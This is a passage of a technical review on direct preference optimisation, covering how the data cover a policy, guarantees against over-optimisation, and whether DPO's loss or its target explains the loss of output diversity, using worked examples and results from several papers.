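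Shared parameters can change this. Fisch and colleagues show how with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one logit and draws each word of a response independently. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good", "bad" and "answer", all equally likely at first, and in the only training pair, "very good answer" is preferred to "very bad answer". The two responses differ in only one word, so training raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad". The margin in the table is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

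| Margin | "very good answer" | "very bad answer" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.467 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.897 |

The chosen response gains a little probability at first, then loses almost all of it to a string that repeats the distinguishing word. A neural language model is sensitive to word order and would not behave this simply, but the example shows how a policy can concentrate heavily on a response that was neither preferred by the labeller nor likely under the reference model.

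Fisch and colleagues propose training a reward model first and then fitting the differences in implicit reward to its scores with a squared error. Because the scores are finite, those differences have finite targets. They tested this on TL;DR summaries with a small PaLM 2 model, varying how often the longer summary won in the training data. When the shorter summary won at least half the time, every version that used a reward model beat DPO and IPO.

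On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without added bias, the gain was small. A version with several reward models beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. If ordinary DPO training ended near the worst minimisers, the gap should have been much larger. Fisch and colleagues selected checkpoints on validation data, so training probably stopped well before reaching those minimisers.

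### Global and partial coverage

How much damage an unseen response can do depends on coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of coverage, assuming that the preference pairs come from the reference policy.

Global coverage means that some number C satisfies π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy, prompt and response. A policy may put all its probability on one response, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so such a C exists for any language model, but it is enormous. The chosen responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked already require C to exceed 10³⁹.

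Partial coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL(π || π_ref) of the reference, so its constant can be much smaller.

Song and colleagues then suppose that a method has learned rewards with a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference. Under this assumption, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum of RLHF's objective by at most a multiple of C√ε, where C is the global constant. For RLHF, the partial constant is enough, because the trained policy's KL from the reference cannot exceed 2R′/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, because it is a log-ratio that can take any value on responses outside the data.

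The RLHF guarantee can still be weak, because the constant for partial coverage is always finite but can be large. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL of κ could make a response up to exp(κ/π(y)) times as likely. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL is 20, so a response that now has probability 0.5 could have become e⁴⁰ times as likely.

### A good fit far from the reference

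To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a policy that fits the data well but has an infinite KL from the reference. There are three responses, and the reference produces only the first two, so the target gives the third zero probability. Their policy's rewards for the first two, calculated with the target's normaliser, are both too low by √ε. It therefore gives each of these responses the target's probability multiplied by exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third.

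With β = 0.1 and an error of 0.01 in each reward, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. Since the reference never produces it, KL(π_θ || π_ref) is infinite, and RLHF's objective is minus infinity for this policy. The error is the same for both covered responses, so it cancels when the two are compared, and DPO's loss on this policy is as low as it can be, even with unlimited labels.

A second construction works even when the reference gives every response positive probability. Suppose the reference produces one response with probability 1/n⁴, and the learned reward is too high by n for that response and exact for all others. The mean squared error of the reward is then 1/n², yet KL(π_ref || π_θ) is at least about n/β − 4 log n. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.01 and the KL is about 91. The policy then produces almost nothing except a response that the reference produces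 once in 10,000 samples, regardless of that response's quality.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that it is unclear whether DPO could output such a policy. The objection is strong when each response has its own logit, because training on pairs of the first two responses would not change the third's logit. If the reference gave the third response zero probability, its probability would stay at zero. So the first construction shows that the loss permits the policy, but not that gradient descent from the reference would find it.

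In an experiment with a separate logit for each of 500 responses, Song and colleagues trained on pairs that covered half of the responses and found that the average probability of the other half rose. This is puzzling because each pair raises one logit by as much as it lowers another. From a uniform start, the covered logits would spread apart while their sum stayed the same, which would increase their total probability and reduce that of the other half. The reported rise must therefore depend on a detail such as the starting policy or the optimiser.

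With shared parameters, training can move probability to unseen responses, sometimes correctly. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, their features are evenly spaced along a line, and the data compare only the first two. A model whose reward is linear in the features learns that reward rises by 4.5 at each step and extends this to the third response. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the third response gets 98.9% of the probability, and the better of the two responses in the data falls from 33% to 1.1%. Song and colleagues print the rewards in the reverse order, which would make the unseen response the worst. They observed the same behaviour with 100 responses and 16 features. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, although it was not in the data.

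Good coverage does not guarantee a good policy either. In the preference reversal in the previous section, DPO lowered the average reward even though C was only 3. This is consistent with the guarantee by Song and colleagues, because it is useful only when ε is small. The restricted policy in the reversal cannot express the true rewards. Its mean squared error is 2 even after the best constant shift, and the rewards range only from 1 to 3.

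Poor coverage and misspecification are separate problems. Poor coverage leaves several policies tied for the lowest loss, but misspecification can make the lowest-loss policy a bad one even when it is unique.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues address the coverage problem with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

L_DPO(θ) + λ KL(π_θ || π_ref).

HyPO uses the same pairs as DPO, but computes its penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO does not require a reward model. Among policies with the same DPO loss, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference. In the table at the start of this section, that is the policy spread over W, G and B.

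They trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch, with three runs per setting and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π_θ \|\| π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty was expected to lower KL. The higher win rate is more informative because it suggests that some of DPO's movement away from the reference was unnecessary. The gain in win rate is less than twice the standard deviation of either method at 1.4B, but it is clearer at 2.8B. When training continued for five epochs, HyPO also kept the 2.8B model closer to the reference than DPO did.

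With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. HyPO also included a length penalty in that experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. Sampling increased training time from 3 to 18 hours per epoch. HyPO still did worse than PPO on TL;DR, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may not explain all of the advantage of online methods. They suggest, for example, that a separate reward model may generalise better.

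### A guarantee without the data distribution

Over-optimisation is the tendency of a model to get worse as it continues to improve on its training objective. Earlier variants of DPO had guarantees against it only if developers knew the distribution that generated the responses or had a policy close to it. Developers often have neither. For example, people who train on UltraFeedback cannot see the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its responses in that dataset.

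*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called PEPO. The method splits the pairs into L separate subsets and trains one model on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO's loss. It then puts the models on a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it.

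Suppose two models each give response A a probability of 0.5 and response B 0.1, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to C and the other gives it to D. If no rescaling is needed, the minimum is 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and zero for C and D, so PEPO produces A 83% of the time and B 17%. Dropping C and D is useful if each model favoured its response by accident, but it loses two good responses if the subsets just happened to represent them unequally.

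The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy π and depends on how well the data cover that policy, as measured by

C_π = E_x[Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)].

If π produces a response half the time and the data distribution produces it once in a thousand samples, that response contributes 250 to C_π. Responses that π never produces contribute nothing, however rare they are in the data. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the largest C_π over all policies, and the rarest response in the data determines that value.

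With high probability, PEPO's score on RLHF's objective falls below that of π by at most roughly

√(C_π · e^R · |X| · |Y|² / N),

where R is the range of the rewards, |X| the number of prompts, |Y| the number of responses and N the number of pairs. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a tabular model, in which every response to every prompt has its own probability. It therefore excludes any generalisation between responses.

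For language models, the bound is too loose to be informative, because |Y| counts every possible text. The proof also requires about 3.5 log(|X||Y|²/δ) models, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is more than 7,500 models. The experiments test the idea behind the theorem more than the theorem itself, because they used between two and four models and mostly took the minimum token by token rather than over whole responses.

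Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with the initial models on AlpacaEval 2, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. PEPO's rose and levelled off when L was at least three for the Llama model and at least two for the 7B models. At each method's best epoch, PEPO scored 76.1% on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral-7B. χ²PO, the best of the earlier methods with guarantees, scored 70.7% and 82.8%. All of these runs used a single random seed.

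They also found that stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest gave a checkpoint with a lower win rate than the best one. Later checkpoints sometimes had both a higher loss and a higher win rate. We would expect this if the pair loss carries little information about the responses the model generates.

### When neither label applies

"Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a policy differs from a target, so they apply only if the data determine a target. For a single prompt where each response has its own logit, DPO's loss has a unique minimiser exactly when each group has at least one recorded win over the other, however we divide the responses into two groups. If one group has beaten the other and never lost to it, raising all the winning group's logits by the same amount always lowers the loss. If the data contain no comparisons between the two groups, raising all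 of one group's logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

The standard version of UltraFeedback contains one pair per prompt, so no prompt in it passes this test. Any limit on what the model learns about a prompt must come from other prompts that share its parameters, an added penalty, or early stopping. When these limits are weak, DPO can approach zero loss in very different ways, and the direction of a KL divergence explains none of them. If each response has its own logit, the model spreads probability over the chosen responses when the pairs do not overlap, and puts nearly all of it on one response when the labels rank all the responses in order. If responses share parameters, the model can put nearly all of its probability on a response that was not in any comparison.

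Even with little data, we can still ask whether the first steps of training favour responses that are already likely, which is what Tajwar and colleagues mean by "mode-seeking". But the answer describes the path of training, not a policy that the data support.

Training two models on separate halves of the data would show how far the data determine the result. Barla and colleagues came close to running this test. To sample exactly from PEPO's distribution, they drew responses from one model and accepted each with a probability that depended on how probable it was under the other models. The acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, so the models were assigning increasingly different probabilities to whole responses. Response length explains part of this, since a 5% difference per token becomes a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens. But if models trained on different halves favour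 different kinds of answer, the concentration of either model reflects the particular pairs it was trained on, and measuring it would not show whether DPO's loss is mode-seeking or mass-covering.

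## How concentrated the target is, and what diversity measurements show

If the data do determine a target and the trained policy matches it exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero, so neither can explain how varied the responses are. The policy will still give the same response almost every time if the target has nearly all its probability on that response. At the values of β that developers normally use, fairly weak preferences are enough to produce such a target.

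### From preferences to odds

Divide the target's formula for one response by its formula for another, and Z(x) cancels:

log(π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this identity to argue that the number of good responses that keep substantial probability depends on the reward gaps, β and the reference policy, and much less on the direction of the KL. They write about reinforcement learning, but DPO has the same target distribution.

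In DPO, the labellers' choices set the scale of the rewards. If y₁'s reward is 1 higher than y₂'s, they prefer y₁ 73% of the time. The table gives the target's odds of y₁ over y₂ when the reference model makes both equally likely.

| Labellers who prefer y₁ | Reward gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ |
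| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 73% | 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Each entry is the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, so the two right-hand columns are the realistic ones. In that paper's interpretation, the percentages are the shares of people who prefer each answer. If 60% prefer one answer and 40% the other, a policy that correctly fits its target at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

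So far, the target in the three-response example has had two equal peaks, which requires labellers to split exactly evenly between A and B. In the version with β = 0.1 and a reward lead of 0.39 over C, raising A's reward by 0.2 makes labellers prefer A to B 55% of the time. The table shows the old and new targets, with the restricted policies (probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1) that are closest to each under each direction of KL between π* and π_θ.

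| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, A and B tied | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL fit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Reverse KL fit (or its mirror image) | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Target, A preferred to B by 55% | 0.879 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Forward KL fit | 0.797 | 0.035 | 0.168 |
| Reverse KL fit | 0.997 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

The target's entropy falls from 0.742 to 0.380. The direction of the KL still affects how often the policy produces the bad response, but both fits now produce A most of the time and B rarely. So a slight preference between two good answers can cause much of the concentration that people attribute to mode-seeking.

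### What the reference contributes

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term of the identity is zero, so their odds under the target are the same as under the reference for any β. If the reference makes one of two equally good answers fifteen times as likely as the other, the target does too. Lowering β only takes probability away from worse answers.

When the rewards differ, β determines whether the response with the higher reward or the one more probable under the reference is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The identity implies that they are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the preferred region switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

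For whole responses, the reference term can be large. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.3 in log-probability per token, the total difference is 30. At β = 0.1, the less likely answer needs a reward lead of 3 to become equally likely, so labellers must prefer it 95% of the time. But a kind of answer usually has many possible wordings, and its probability is the sum over all of them, so the odds between two specific responses can overstate the odds between the kinds of answer they represent.

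GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning to output either 1 or 2, in a required format. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

The identity doesn't predict this result, though they present it as a consequence of the target. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was extreme, a policy that produces only 1s has gone further than the target, and any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction. The training process is a more likely cause. Once every output is correct, the reward no longer distinguishes 1 from 2, and only a weak penalty opposes random drift towards one of them. After the model stops sampling the other answer, reinforcement learning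 has no signal to bring it back.

The proposed remedy, MARA, changes the target. It picks a good response z that is likely under the reference and gives every other good response y the reward r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). The log term exactly cancels the differences in reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely under the target. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often.

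The results were less clear on open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B. The average number of functionally different answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.14 after MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. The average was 4.62 when MARA used a forward-KL penalty. However, every trained model was less diverse than the original by a measure based on sentence embeddings.

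### Does the penalty make DPO mode-seeking?

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* both attribute mode-seeking in DPO to the penalty KL(π_θ || π_ref).

If the penalty caused the loss of diversity, a stronger penalty should cause a greater loss. The effect of β is generally the opposite, since a large β keeps the target close to the reference and its variety, while a small β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. The reason is visible when we split the penalty in two:

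KL(π_θ || π_ref) = −H(π_θ) − E_{y∼π_θ}[log π_ref(y|x)].

Minimising the KL penalty rewards entropy, H(π_θ), and discourages text to which the reference model assigns low probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of diversity to the expected-reward term and says that the penalty only opposes that loss.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference does. The optimal policy does have this property, but it doesn't guarantee diverse samples. If the odds between two responses are 22,000 to 1, a user who samples a hundred times will almost certainly see only the more likely one.

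Training fits the policy to the target. If a restricted policy had to fit only the reference, the penalty would make it seek modes, but the same penalty allows targets of any shape. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with a mixture of two Gaussians. If the reward equals β times the log-ratio of the mixture to the reference, the optimal policy is the mixture itself, with both peaks in their intended proportions.

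In reinforcement learning, the penalty helps define the target π* and also affects how the policy approaches it, because the penalised objective equals a constant minus β KL(π_θ || π*). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, makes both roles explicit. DPO keeps only the first role, using the penalty to derive the formula that links reward to policy and then fitting the policy by maximum likelihood on pairs. So a claim about KL(π_θ || π_ref) concerns which target DPO has, and we would need a claim about KL(π_θ || π*) to describe how DPO misses it.

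### Changing the penalty: f-DPO

Wang and colleagues replace the reverse-KL penalty with other divergences from the reference. A function f defines each one, and their loss, f-DPO, is

−log σ(β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))),

where f′ is the derivative of f. For the reverse-KL penalty, f′(u) = log u + 1, the ones cancel, and the result is ordinary DPO. For the forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref || π_θ), f′(u) = −1/u. Both versions fit the labellers' choices with the same logistic likelihood, so the change affects the target and leaves the pairwise divergence, KL(p* || p_θ), as it was.

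Solving for the policy in the forward case gives the target that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for reinforcement learning with this penalty:

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x, y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Small rewards gaps no longer have exponential effects. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference and a 73% preference, the worse response gets 4.8% of the probability at β = 0.1, against 0.005% under DPO's usual target. At β = 0.01 it gets 0.5%, so the forward penalty also produces a concentrated target when β is small enough.

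The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues, from 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the responses share, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the proportion of two-word sequences that are unique. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric compromise between the two KLs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
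|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Diversity rose as the penalty moved towards forward KL, as expected from the change of target, but accuracy fell almost as steadily. If accuracy here means how often the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, guessing would score 50%, and the forward-KL model had learned little about the preferences. It may have stayed diverse mainly because it stayed close to the reference model. Tuning β separately for each penalty and comparing diversity at equal accuracy would show whether the forward penalty gives more diversity for the same amount of learning.

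The gradient of the forward version also fits poorly with the theory that negative gradients reduce diversity. This version produced the most diverse model in the table, yet its loss rewards making rejected responses less likely more than the other losses do. With β = 0.1, making the chosen response ten times as likely adds 0.09 to the margin inside σ, and no increase can add more than 0.1. Making the rejected response ten times less likely adds 0.9. In ordinary DPO, each change adds 0.23.

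### Changing the entropy: H-DPO

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* starts from a case in which reverse KL does not seek a mode. When its authors fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two by minimising reverse KL, the fit covered both peaks and the valley between them. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy term in the penalty by a number α. In the loss, this only changes the coefficient of the trained policy from β to αβ:

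−log σ(αβ log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

H-DPO's target is proportional to π_ref^(1/α) exp(r/(αβ)), so it is DPO's target raised to the power 1/α and renormalised. This is the distribution we would get if we could sample whole responses from DPO's target at temperature α. Odds of 7.4 under DPO's target become 12.3 with α = 0.8 and 5.3 with α = 1.2.

The H-DPO experiments trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback after supervised fine-tuning. The diversity figures below are for a sampling temperature of 1.

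| α | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.574 |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | 0.364 | 0.590 |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
| 1.1 | 1.483 | 0.293 | 0.652 |
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.690 |

Entropy was 76% higher at α = 1.2 than at α = 0.8. The preference pairs and the kind of likelihood were the same throughout, so we can attribute the difference to the target rather than to a change in the direction of the divergence.

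Lower entropy sometimes came with better scores. At α = 0.9, the average score over three runs rose from 26.4% to 28.8% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, although the runs varied by about two points. On the instruction-following test IFEval, it rose from 59.6% to 60.9%. The larger α of 1.1 helped on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. Sampling temperature complicates the comparison, because on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, models with a smaller α could run at a higher temperature and produce more varied text without scoring lower.

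### Diversity after each stage of training

Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before a last stage of reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after every stage for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. They compared three lineages from the same base model:

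- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct went through the same three stages with answers from a wider range of sources and without reasoning traces.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between sentence embeddings of the answers, which is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

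| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think had left after supervised fine-tuning, and over a third of what Instruct had. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think lost its diversity at supervised fine-tuning and Instruct at DPO. The conclusion about Instruct needs some care, because its supervised fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. That stage raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, and DPO then removed about as much as it had restored.

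The individual tasks vary more than the averages suggest. Each entry here is the embedding distance before and after DPO.

| Task | Base model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.090 → 0.064 | 0.282 → 0.083 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 → 0.205 | 0.276 → 0.225 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.061 → 0.052 | 0.105 → 0.141 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 → 0.061 | 0.132 → 0.071 |
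| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 → 0.114 | 0.179 → 0.096 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.081 → 0.084 | 0.111 → 0.073 |

DPO raised diversity by about a third for Instruct on GSM8K, and very slightly for Think on three other tasks. Diversity can rise even when DPO fits its target perfectly. In the second three-response example, where the reference mostly produces the bad response, the entropy is 0.59 for the reference and 0.95 for the target. DPO should increase diversity whenever the reference concentrates on a response that labellers dislike.

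Karouzos and colleagues call DPO "mode-seeking by construction". They suggest that it changed Think less because the gradients were small, since chosen and rejected responses were both already close to the model's mode. But every pair has a weight of one half when DPO begins, however concentrated the policy is, and narrowing the model does not make the responses in a fixed dataset more alike. A simpler explanation is that Think had little diversity left to lose.

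Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied an older model, OLMo-2-7B, with a different kind of measure. A separate language model processes ten responses to the same prompt in sequence. If the responses are alike, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. The score is how hard the tenth remains to predict, in bits per byte, multiplied by a coherence factor so that gibberish does not count as diverse.

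| Prompts | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage on both sets of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 76% of the total fall on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench, while DPO accounted for about 22% and 32%, respectively. The score depends partly on how predictable each response is on its own, so a model that adopts a plain, regular style will score lower even if it still expresses ten different ideas.

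### Why a fall in diversity does not identify the divergence

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single fall in diversity in both the Think lineage and OLMo-2, even though it minimises a mass-covering divergence, the forward KL from the data to the policy. Diversity fell because the policy covered a narrow set of data. A fall in diversity therefore does not show that a training objective is mode-seeking.

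RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, even though its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and nothing else in the objective protected diversity. But it was also far from the highest attainable reward. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their diversity therefore doesn't show that the objective preserves it, because a policy that is still close to the base model stays diverse even if further training on the same objective would make it less so.

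Part of the measured loss of diversity also comes from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone, for tasks where they could check correctness. On IFEval, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of it occurred among correct answers. The share that remained was between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Minimising either forward or reverse KL can lead a policy to stop giving wrong answers, so the loss from removing mistakes doesn't show which one training minimised.

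The choice of measure can reverse the result. On story prompts, the Think lineage's final model used many different words to tell similar stories. Over the lineage, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

A fall in diversity at the DPO stage has several possible causes. The target may be narrow because β is small. Labellers may prefer typical text, which Khoriaty and colleagues gave as their reason for expecting diversity to fall. The squeezing effect may have moved probability to tokens that were already likely, or the preference pairs may have left out some good answers. Comparing the policy's diversity with the base model's cannot separate these causes from a reverse-KL fit, because the base model is not DPO's target.

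### A controlled comparison

To identify the divergence, an experiment must compare the policy with its target. Ji and colleagues came closest with their plot of density ratios, but they could estimate the ideal policy only on completions that the reference had generated. A task with a short list of valid answers would avoid that problem. Experimenters could extend the 1-or-2 task to perhaps ten valid answers of several tokens each, some of them rare under the reference, with one more category for all other text. They would assign a reward to each category, measure its probability under the reference, and compute the target exactly from the formula for π*.

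Two copies of the model would then train on the same pairs with the same β, one minimising KL(p* || p_θ) on each pair, as DPO does, and the other minimising KL(p_θ || p*). Both should use the true preference probability p* instead of a single winner, because both losses are lowest at the same margin when the probabilities are exact, whereas EXO's pair loss has a different optimum from DPO's when the labels are hard. Repeating the comparison with larger groups of responses would show whether the results approach those of minimising the forward and reverse KL between whole policies.

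The experimenters should also vary how much of the network they train, from all of it down to a small adapter. If they train the whole network, both copies should eventually reach π* and differ only in how fast they get there. If the direction of the divergence controls diversity, the copies' final outputs should differ more as the trainable part shrinks. The copy trained with the reversed loss should drop valid answers that π* includes, while the DPO copy should keep them but produce more invalid text.

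Two further variations would test the main alternatives. The first is to divide the rewards and β by the same number. This leaves the target π* unchanged, so any resulting change in the policy's diversity must come from the flatter preferences and the tempering. The second is to use a reference whose most common answer is a bad one. Squeezing would make that answer more common, while a reverse-KL fit to π* would make it rarer.
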